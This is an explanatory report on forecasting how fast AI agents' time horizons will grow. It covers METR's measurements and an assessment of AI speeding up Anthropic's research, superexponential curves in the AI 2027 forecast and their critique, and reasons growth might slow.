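A sensible compromise would be to have experts estimate how long most tasks take and to time people on a random sample. Timing one person on each of ten month-long tasks would take 1,670 hours and cost $167,000 at $100 an hour. This could show whether the experts' estimates are wrong by a factor of two on average, though it wouldn't give a precise time for any single task because workers' speeds vary a good deal.

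Forecasters can also delay the problem by using the 80% horizon, which is shorter, so it stays within the range of existing tasks for longer. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, and METR has many more tasks of about that length than of longer ones. At the current pace, the gap between the model's 80% and 50% horizons gives forecasters roughly eight or nine extra months. Measuring an 80% horizon of a month would still require tasks longer than a month.

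### Horizons inferred from other benchmarks

Another substitute avoids long tasks entirely. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single benchmark can't separate a bad model from an extremely bad one, because both score zero, or a good model from an extremely good one, because both get full marks. The index links benchmarks of different difficulty through the models that have taken several of them. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and Epoch can use such comparisons to place all the models on one scale.

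Forecasters then convert the index into a time horizon. Among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a work-month. By this rule, a model scoring about 29 points higher on the index would reach a work-month.

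The rule gives plausible results for current models. Naam's comparison with company data implies that the rule gives 80% horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nine hours for OpenAI's. If GPT-6 Astra has the same gap between its 50% and 80% horizons as Mythos Preview, METR's work-week figure corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

The previous section counted Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours as some support for METR's result. It comes from the same kind of conversion, but uses Anthropic's internal index instead of ECI. It is four to six times the 80% horizons that ECI implies, which fits if it refers to a 50% success rate. The estimate is only partly independent of METR, because any conversion from an index to hours has to be calibrated on METR's measured horizons. Anthropic's index is also harder for outsiders to check than a public one.

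Inferred horizons are much less reliable at a month, where there are no measured horizons to calibrate them on. A small error in the conversion rate grows with every doubling. If a doubling takes six ECI points, the model 29 points above Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 90 hours. If it takes four, the horizon would be about 470 hours. The calculation also assumes that a doubling takes the same number of points at a month as at an hour, which amounts to assuming the exponential trend continues as long as the index rises steadily.

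## Why might horizons grow faster than exponentially as they lengthen?

Forecasters have two reasons to think that each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the one before. The intrinsic argument is that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require less improvement than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, so AI that improves steadily would get through the later doublings faster. The feedback argument is that AI systems help people build better AI systems, which speeds up progress, so long horizons arrive sooner. Recent data give some support to the feedback argument but can't yet test the intrinsic one, which mainly concerns tasks much longer than a week.

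### Does AI that matches people have an infinite horizon?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made the intrinsic argument when METR published its trend in March 2025. He found it hard to believe that an AI that could reliably do tasks that take professionals ten years would fail at 160-year tasks, and that developers would need four more doublings, or about two more years, to reach them. An agent that can manage a ten-year project presumably has most of what a longer one requires. At some point, AI should therefore jump to tasks of any length, and the doublings should get shorter before that. He suggested that each might take 10% less time than the last. He and his colleague Eli Lifland calculated that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028. Kokotajlo defined AGI as AI that does everything at least as well as professionals and more cheaply.

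When asked why the jump had to happen, Kokotajlo defined a "ten-year AGI" as an AI that does everything professionals can do in ten years or less, just as well and at lower cost. Full AGI meets that standard for every length of time, so its horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate is always finite, so it could never reach full AGI.

The conclusion follows from Kokotajlo's definition of a time horizon, but METR uses a different one. He compares AI with people at each task length, whereas METR finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, regardless of how often people succeed. Kokotajlo accepted that under METR's definition, horizons could in principle grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite.

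It is also doubtful that people have an infinite horizon. METR's human times leave out the people who failed, which matters most for very ambitious tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, so it would be a seven-year task on METR's scale. But mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than three centuries, and a typical expert given seven years would almost certainly have failed. If researchers counted failures, people's success rate would probably fall as tasks got longer, giving them a finite 50% horizon. An AI with a finite horizon could then match people at every task length.

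Tasks of 160 years raise a further problem, because nobody works that long. A year's work by a 160-person organisation isn't equivalent to 160 years of work by one person, because METR excludes work that people can split into independent pieces, and software teams lose time to coordination as they grow.

Chess shows how a time horizon could rise sharply without any acceleration in AI. Suppose we measured the best chess program by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat it. That number would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then become infinite, because no amount of thinking would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown no such jump. An infinite time horizon for AI agents could likewise mean only that comparison with people no longer works as a measure of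 their ability.

So even if horizons must eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when doubling times start to shorten. They might be shortening already, or they might start to shorten only when AI comes close to what the best professionals achieve over several years. The shortening affects a forecast of month-long tasks only if it starts before horizons reach 167 hours.

### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

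Kokotajlo also argues that doubling times could shorten earlier. An agent that can do tasks up to a certain length but fails at longer ones must lack some skill that hardly matters for short tasks and is crucial for long ones. For example, an agent barely needs to track which parts of a five-minute task it has finished, but it can't do a week's work without keeping track. Once it can do this reliably over a week, the same skill may be enough for a month. Nikola Jurkovic, who also expected the trend to speed up before 2029, gave planning as another example. If an agent's ability to plan carries over from week-long to year-long tasks, its time horizon could go through the 5.6 doublings between them very quickly.

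This version of the argument assumes only that each doubling of the horizon requires less improvement than the last, so going from one hour to ten is harder than going from one year to ten. It does not require the horizon to ever become infinite. One participant in the 2025 discussion ended up less convinced by the argument from definitions and more interested in this one.

One objection, from Trinley Goldenberg, is that skills improve gradually, so an agent might get a little better at planning with each model and never reach a point where long tasks suddenly become feasible. Kokotajlo agreed that gradual improvement is more likely but thought his conclusion still held. He is right that gradual improvement can still produce shorter doubling times, but only if each doubling needs a smaller improvement than the last, which is the point in dispute.

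The more serious objection is that skills for long tasks may be harder to learn. Companies have fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones to train on, and each example takes far more computing to process. Going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than earlier doublings did, but an agent could still take longer to learn them. Long projects may also require abilities of their own, since many people who do a week's work well can't run a project that lasts several years.

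Nobody has counted the skills that tasks of different lengths require, so forecasters have to use their judgement to choose how quickly doubling times shorten. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, said this was why the paper left out a superexponential forecast. He basically agreed with Kokotajlo, and the paper has a paragraph saying that AGI would have an infinite horizon. But he and his co-authors thought a superexponential forecast was too speculative for an academic paper, because they could not tell from their data whether each doubling should take 10% or 20% less time than the last. They also thought that their two exponential trends already covered most of the range for month-long tasks.

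Whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the last hardly affects when horizons reach a month, but it matters much more for longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 40 hours. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes the same time, horizons reach a work-month in 7.4 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, this takes 7.0 months, and if each is 20% shorter, 6.6 months. Reaching a work-year takes 20 months if the doubling time stays constant, 16 months with 10% shortening and 13 months with 20%.

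### When AI speeds up AI research

The feedback argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, not on task length as such. As horizons grow, companies can hand more of their research to agents. If the research then goes faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models speed up research again. In the September 2025 AXRP interview, David Rein said METR would become much more concerned about this at a horizon of about 40 hours, because companies might then be able to delegate weeks of work. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about that long.

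Faster research makes growth superexponential only if the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research just once, a doubling time of four months would fall to two and stay there. The horizon would grow faster, but still exponentially.

People already disagreed about this in March 2025. Some argued that METR's trend included the effect of AI assistance, since engineers were reporting that AI made them more than three times as fast. They said forecasters who added a further acceleration would be counting that effect twice. Kokotajlo replied that AI had so far sped up overall progress by only a few per cent, too little to see in the data, and that the effect would be large later. They disagreed partly because one side was talking about coding speed and the other about overall progress. An engineer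 who writes code three times as fast still has to choose experiments and wait for them to run, so a large gain in coding may produce only a small gain in research.

By 2026 the coding gains were much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled it under every economic model he considered. He assumed that code was as good and as concise as before 2025, which may well be wrong if agents write longer code than people do. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

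### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on feedback comes from inside a company. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how much staff used AI. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

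METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It based this mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in about two.

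The estimate varies with the method, as the table shows. The figures for other analysis choices and for all developers' models come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

| Estimate of the speed-up | Central figure | Range |
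| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 | – |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest models | 1.7 | – |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, if Anthropic's progress is running at twice the old rate, it would run at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3.

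All these figures are far below what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into the company's. METR was also cautious because its own randomised trial in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by about 20% on average, and that the developers badly misjudged the effect.

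People still direct the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up work by assisting researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these will matter more soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

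### Doubts about the assessment

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redacted evidence also allowed several interpretations, and staff at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

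The comparison also depends on the earlier period. METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or that the company's earlier scores may have understated it. Either would make the recent year look faster than it was. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers' models is consistent with that explanation, but METR also considered the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Both 1.4 and 1.9 are well above 1, but the lower ratio leaves much less acceleration for AI to explain.

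METR has stronger evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and the only alternative METR could confidently rule out was faster growth in training compute. That doesn't rule out the temporary boost from reinforcement learning described in *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, which could have happened without total training compute growing any faster.

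METR's conclusion also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. The METR staff on the project disagreed, though most came to believe in about a twofold speed-up. They had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since it would have to overcome diminishing returns and dependence on computing power.

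METR could also have underestimated the speed-up. Some growth rates rose further towards the end of the period, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall.

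### Sooner automation or self-sustaining acceleration

Even a confirmed twofold speed-up wouldn't show that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who models AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will then accelerate until AI far exceeds human abilities, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Davidson changed his mind strongly about the first, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about the second.

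Progress can keep accelerating on its own only if the feedback loop is strong enough to speed it up even when computing power stays fixed. Suppose a round of research raises the capabilities index by ten points. If the better models then help researchers gain twelve points in the next round, in the same time and with the same computers, each round will be larger than the last. If the next round gains only seven, progress slows unless companies add computing power.

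Davidson divides the loop into three stages. In the first stage, more capable models supply more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labour at Anthropic.

In the second stage, the extra labour increases total research effort. Researchers need computers to run experiments as well as people to design them, so more labour may achieve little if computing power doesn't grow with it. Rein said in 2025 that progress might stay limited by computing power and data even if research labour grew by several orders of magnitude. Davidson argues that Anthropic's speed-up rules out the strongest version of this view, because progress sped up when labour grew faster but computing power didn't. The limit could still appear later, when companies have automated more of the work. Some algorithms may also work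 only at larger scale, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover or use them.

The second stage depends heavily on METR's attribution. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, it is hard to argue that computing power strictly limits progress. If AI made progress only 1.2 times as fast, as in the low case above, that would be consistent with most bottleneck theories, and Davidson's argument against them would be much weaker.

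In the third stage, more research effort produces more capable models, and Davidson raised his estimate here only a little. Some recent progress came from improvements becoming easier to find, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from companies putting in more effort. He notes that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate for this stage more, since something else must have made progress faster.

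Davidson is unsure whether a self-sustaining acceleration will happen, and he is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project is. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. That would shorten a four-month doubling time to between 1.3 and 2 months. Horizons would then grow very quickly but still exponentially, until something changed the pace again.

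### How the two explanations would look in the data

Measured horizons should bend upwards under both arguments, so a bend alone wouldn't show which is right. The capabilities index can help distinguish them. If AI is speeding up research, the index and the horizon should both rise faster. If instead longer tasks are easier to reach, the horizon should grow faster while the index rises at its usual pace, so each doubling of the horizon takes fewer index points.

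Anthropic's data show the index speeding up, which is consistent with feedback but isn't what the intrinsic argument predicts. There is also no sign so far that each doubling of the horizon takes fewer index points than the last, since the index and METR's tests imply similar 80% horizons for OpenAI's leading model. But this is a weak test, because the predicted horizon would have been only an hour or two longer if each doubling since Claude Mythos Preview had taken 10% fewer points than the one before.

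METR found that the index's pace of growth had doubled, but measured horizons don't yet show the same speedup. The best 50% horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and about every 3.4 months from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the pace had doubled for horizons too, the best one would have passed 200 hours by September, five times what METR measured.

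Part of the explanation is that METR's assessment includes models the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better versions of itself), the blogger thezvi concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise steady progress. Only the internal models make a lasting acceleration clear. If METR is right, horizons should rise noticeably faster as Anthropic releases those models. But a single change in growth rate, which is what the index shows so far, would support only a steeper exponential. To support a superexponential, the speed-up would have to grow from one generation of models to the next. The estimate did rise from Anthropic's 1.7 to METR's 1.9 when the newest models were included, but that difference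 is well within the margin of error.

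## What does it mean when a forecast curve reaches infinity on a finite date?

If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the formula gives an infinite horizon at the end of it. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blowup. Its date depends on the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which later doublings shorten. Forecasters can estimate the length of the first doubling from METR's data, but they choose the percentage largely by judgement. As the previous section showed, that choice hardly affects the forecast for month-long tasks but largely determines the forecasts for much longer ones.

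### How endless doublings fit into 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction d less than the one before. If D is 4 months and d is 10%, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The first n doublings together take

D + D(1 − d) + D(1 − d)² + … + D(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ = (D/d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

The right-hand side is the sum of a geometric series. As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches D/d without passing it. For example, if D is 4 months and d is 50%, all the doublings together take 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 8 months, which is 4/0.5. If d is 10%, they take 40 months.

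The same equation gives the horizon at any time t before the blowup. Setting the sum equal to t and solving for n gives the number of doublings so far:

n = ln(1 − t·d/D) / ln(1 − d)

The horizon is the starting value H₀ doubled n times, which simplifies to

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t·d/D)^(−a), where a = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

For d = 10%, a is about 6.6. As t approaches D/d, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because it is raised to a negative power, the result grows to infinity. As d approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary exponential from the first section.

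The table applies both formulas to a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling of 4 months.

| Horizon reached | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-week | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Work-month | 3.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Work-year | 7.0 | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| 10 work-years | 10.3 | 41.2 | 26.5 |
| 100 work-years | 13.6 | 54.4 | 30.5 |
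| Infinite | no limit | never | 40 |

The two curves reach a work-week within days of each other, so GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon fits both equally well. They reach a work-month only six weeks apart, less than the usual time between one leading model and the next. The gap grows to seven months at a work-year and more than a year at ten work-years.

Other values of d give the same pattern. The next table keeps the 16-hour start and 4-month first doubling and changes only the shortening.

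| Each doubling shorter by | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Months to infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 13.5 | 27.9 | never |
| 1% | 13.4 | 27.0 | 400 |
| 5% | 12.7 | 24.0 | 80 |
| 10% | 12.0 | 20.8 | 40 |
| 15% | 11.3 | 18.1 | 27 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20 |

Shortening each successive doubling time by even 1% eventually produces a blowup, but at 1% it is 33 years away, and the curve reaches a work-year less than a month before the exponential does. Knowing only that growth is superexponential therefore tells us very little about dates. The starting horizon doesn't affect the time to infinity, because D/d doesn't contain H₀. A curve that reaches infinity in 40 months from a 16-hour start would also take 40 months from a 16-second start with the same D and d.

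### The curve in the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast to use such a curve is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities within about a year of automating coding. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do every coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, time-horizon extension, projects METR's trend until it reaches the horizon Lifland and Jurkovic think a superhuman coder needs.

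The method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The two forecasters, Lifland and Jurkovic, chose median thresholds of ten years and about six weeks of human work. Lifland's was ten years because he thought METR's tasks were much easier than real engineering. The method then runs many simulations, drawing new values for the uncertain numbers in each one.

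The shape of the curve also varied between runs. Lifland gave 45% probability to an exponential, 45% to a superexponential in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a curve that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also included AI speeding up research. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

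Without the speed-up and the other adjustments, the superexponential version reaches infinity 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's, which is about 80 times longer, after 37. The exponential version reaches the same thresholds after 45 and 73 months, so the gap between them is 28 months instead of eight.

Near a blowup, forecasters can disagree widely about how capable an AI has to be and still roughly agree on when it will arrive. This makes the forecast look more robust than it is, because the agreement comes from the assumed curve. Daniel Filan raised this point when interviewing Lifland in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026). Lifland agreed and added that it depends on how much the doubling times shorten.

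The AI 2027 website also showed a graph of the horizon trend in which, according to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, although the simulations used 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months at 15%, compared with 45 months at 10%. The graph was a simplified drawing made separately from the simulations, with the percentage raised as a rough allowance for AI speeding up research.

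### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. Lifland and Jurkovic had described their superexponential curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation and found that the date when the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

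The model also fixed d at exactly 10% in every run. It allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time and the threshold, but d matters at least as much. Lifland later told AXRP that they had set d crudely, because 10% seemed roughly reasonable.

A model of steadily changing growth should also give sensible values for past years, but titotal found that this one did not. Its factor for how much AI speeds up research was about 1.1 for 2025 but about 0.6 for 2022. A factor of 1 means no effect, so the model implied that AI tools were slowing researchers down in 2022. The superexponential curve, combined with these speed-ups, also missed METR's measured horizons by a wide margin. Even the version labelled exponential was superexponential in practice, because the speed-ups shortened its doubling times too.

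The most damaging objection to forecasting in general came from fitting two curves to the same METR data. One was the type used in AI 2027, in which the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The other also accelerates, but gradually, and never reaches infinity on a finite date. Both have three adjustable parameters and fit the data almost equally well. For 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

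The critique was also right that the 15% graph did not come from the model. Project members had used the graph on social media and in a blog post to argue that new measurements supported their forecast. Lifland checked it and agreed that it wasn't representative of the actual simulation runs.

### The reply and the corrected dates

The AI Futures Project replied in late 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It rejected most of the criticisms, accepted several, and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. The main mistake was a programming error in the speed-up factor. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI making research about 3.1 times as fast, instead of the 1.9 times Lifland had intended. Correcting this error alone made the median date nine months later.

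Lifland had already moved the median for the time-horizon method once, from August 2027 to February 2029, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson, in May 2025. The largest change, accounting properly for diminishing returns, added 13 months. Diminishing returns here means that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. Letting the shortening begin at longer horizons in some runs added another five months. With all the corrections, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

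The 27-month shift is almost as long as the forecast's original horizon of about 28 months. Most of it came from the part of the model in which AI speeds up research. The authors kept the superexponential curve and wrote that they should have given it more than 45% weight. By 2026, Lifland had raised his own weight to 90%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a successor model that puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models did.

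The AI Futures Project replied to the 15-nanosecond example that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons lengthen, an AI with a very short horizon must also have a much longer doubling time. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first doubling from there would take about 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity in 163 years.

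That answer is sound, but it assumes the same 10% reduction in doubling time for every earlier doubling, which can be checked against the data. The bare curve, run backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, takes 69 months to reach two seconds, METR's 80% horizon for GPT-3. The actual gap between the two releases was 57 months, and an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months gives only 40. So the superexponential is closer, and the authors also found that it fitted the past much better once they had corrected the bug. They called this partly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. They also give little weight to the earliest models, whose horizons of a few seconds are based on a different kind of task.

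GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon is about eight hours. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the superexponential curve without the speed-ups gives 5.7 hours for September 2026, which is a little too low, and the exponential gives 3.4 hours. The original model was much too fast once the speed-ups were included. By titotal's calculation, the model's superexponential curve would pass a six-week horizon in mid-2026 with Jurkovic's median settings. These results don't establish that doubling times are shortening, because an exponential with a constant doubling time of three and a half months would also have reached eight hours by September.

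### What an infinite horizon could mean

METR's method in its present form can't produce an infinite horizon. The fitted curve gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β, where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β is above zero, the chance of success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, so h is always finite. An infinite horizon would require β to fall to zero, so that the agent's chance of success no longer depended on the length of the task.

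A horizon can grow extremely fast as β approaches zero. The earlier agent had a 16-hour horizon and a β of 0.86. If later agents do no better on one-hour tasks but β halves, the horizon becomes 16², or 256 hours. If β halves again, it becomes 65,536 hours, about 33 work-years. These agents would have improved only at keeping their success rate up as tasks get longer. Lifland expects the success curve to flatten in this way before the horizon goes to infinity, but he told AXRP that this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

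The AI Futures Project describes three ways the success rate of an AI much better than people might change as tasks get longer. It could rise, because longer tasks allow more time and computing power for correcting mistakes. It could fall but level off above 80%, or it could drop below 80% only on extraordinarily long tasks. The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the third. The project thinks the first two are much more likely. Lifland and Jurkovic had earlier doubted, in a footnote to their 2025 forecast, that horizons on METR's definition would ever become infinite.

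They support this view with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. If a task takes a normal programmer a year, a sped-up programmer could attempt it 100 times in that year. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. The argument assumes that the attempts are independent, that the programmer can tell when one has worked, and that the chance per attempt stays above about 1.6% at every task length. The last assumption is doubtful for the most ambitious projects, where nearly everyone who tries may fail for the same reason.

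*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a more practical reason. An agent that keeps noticing its mistakes and recovering from them can work for as long as a task requires. The group believes that progress on software tasks with easily checked results is already well into the stage where each doubling is easier than the last. Because an agent has to notice a mistake before it can recover, this argument supports an infinite horizon for checkable software much better than for work in general.

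Time horizons can't be measured beyond the amount of work one person can do in a career. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a generous quarter of that time programming does ten years of programming in total. No single person could be timed on a longer task. In the first table, the superexponential curve passes ten work-years after 26.5 months, so its last 13.5 months cover tasks that METR could never time a person doing. Lifland avoids this problem by assuming that a person with unlimited time would eventually finish, but the horizon is then hypothetical rather than measured.

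### Whether the curves are unphysical

After the date on which it reaches infinity, the formula no longer describes any real quantity. When titotal entered 2030 into the AI 2027 curve, it gave a negative number of hours with an imaginary part. People have trusted such curves before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The fit had been excellent, but within about ten years the growth rate of the world's population began to fall.

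titotal acknowledged that the objection doesn't rule out using the curve for a limited stretch. The AI 2027 simulation stops at the threshold for a superhuman coder, so it never uses a value at or beyond the blowup. Unlike a population, a time horizon can become infinite while the AI's underlying ability stays finite, as in the chess example. The authors expect no blowup in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes no comparison with human working time.

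A more serious weakness is that the formula shortens each successive doubling time by the same percentage. Lifland tried to test this by estimating how hard the jumps between different horizons are, then calculating what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a shortening of about 7% per doubling. Comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years gave about 30%. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity in 57 months at 7% and in 13 months at 30%.

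His estimates suggest that the shortening becomes substantial only at horizons of weeks to months. Suppose horizons double every four months from 16 hours until they reach a work-month, 13.5 months later, and the doublings shorten only after that. If the later doublings shorten by 10% each time, the curve reaches infinity 40 months after horizons reach a work-month. If they shorten by 30% each time, it does so after 13 months. No measurement of an agent whose horizon is shorter than a work-month could distinguish these two cases.

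Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that this is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

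## Why might growth slow once tasks last longer than a day?

People who expect growth to slow give four main reasons. Long tasks give an agent little feedback to learn from. Month-long training tasks are hard to build. Long projects depend on judgement that short tasks barely test. Finally, the fast growth since 2024 may have come from gains that companies can make only once. All four are plausible, but horizons have grown from an hour to about a work-week without visibly slowing. If a slowdown began now, it would probably take about a year to show up in METR's data.

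### Late and rare rewards

Companies train agents on long tasks largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Often the agent gets only a pass or a fail at the end, however long the task was. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord measures this feedback in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass or fail therefore provides at most one bit, when the agent succeeds half the time, and about 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time.

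In pre-training, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. This provides about three bits of information per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 produced about a million tokens on a task that takes people an hour and a half. If each attempt is graded only as a pass or fail, reinforcement learning on such tasks would therefore provide at most one bit per million tokens.

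The table extends this estimate to longer tasks, assuming that token use grows in proportion to human time. The costs follow *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) in assuming 64 attempts at each task and a price of $15 per million tokens, which was the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time.

| Human time for the task | Tokens per attempt | Most bits per million tokens | Computing cost of 64 attempts |
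| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 hours | 1 million | 1 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 11 million | 0.09 | $10,000 |
| 40 hours | 27 million | 0.04 | $26,000 |
| 167 hours | 111 million | 0.009 | $107,000 |

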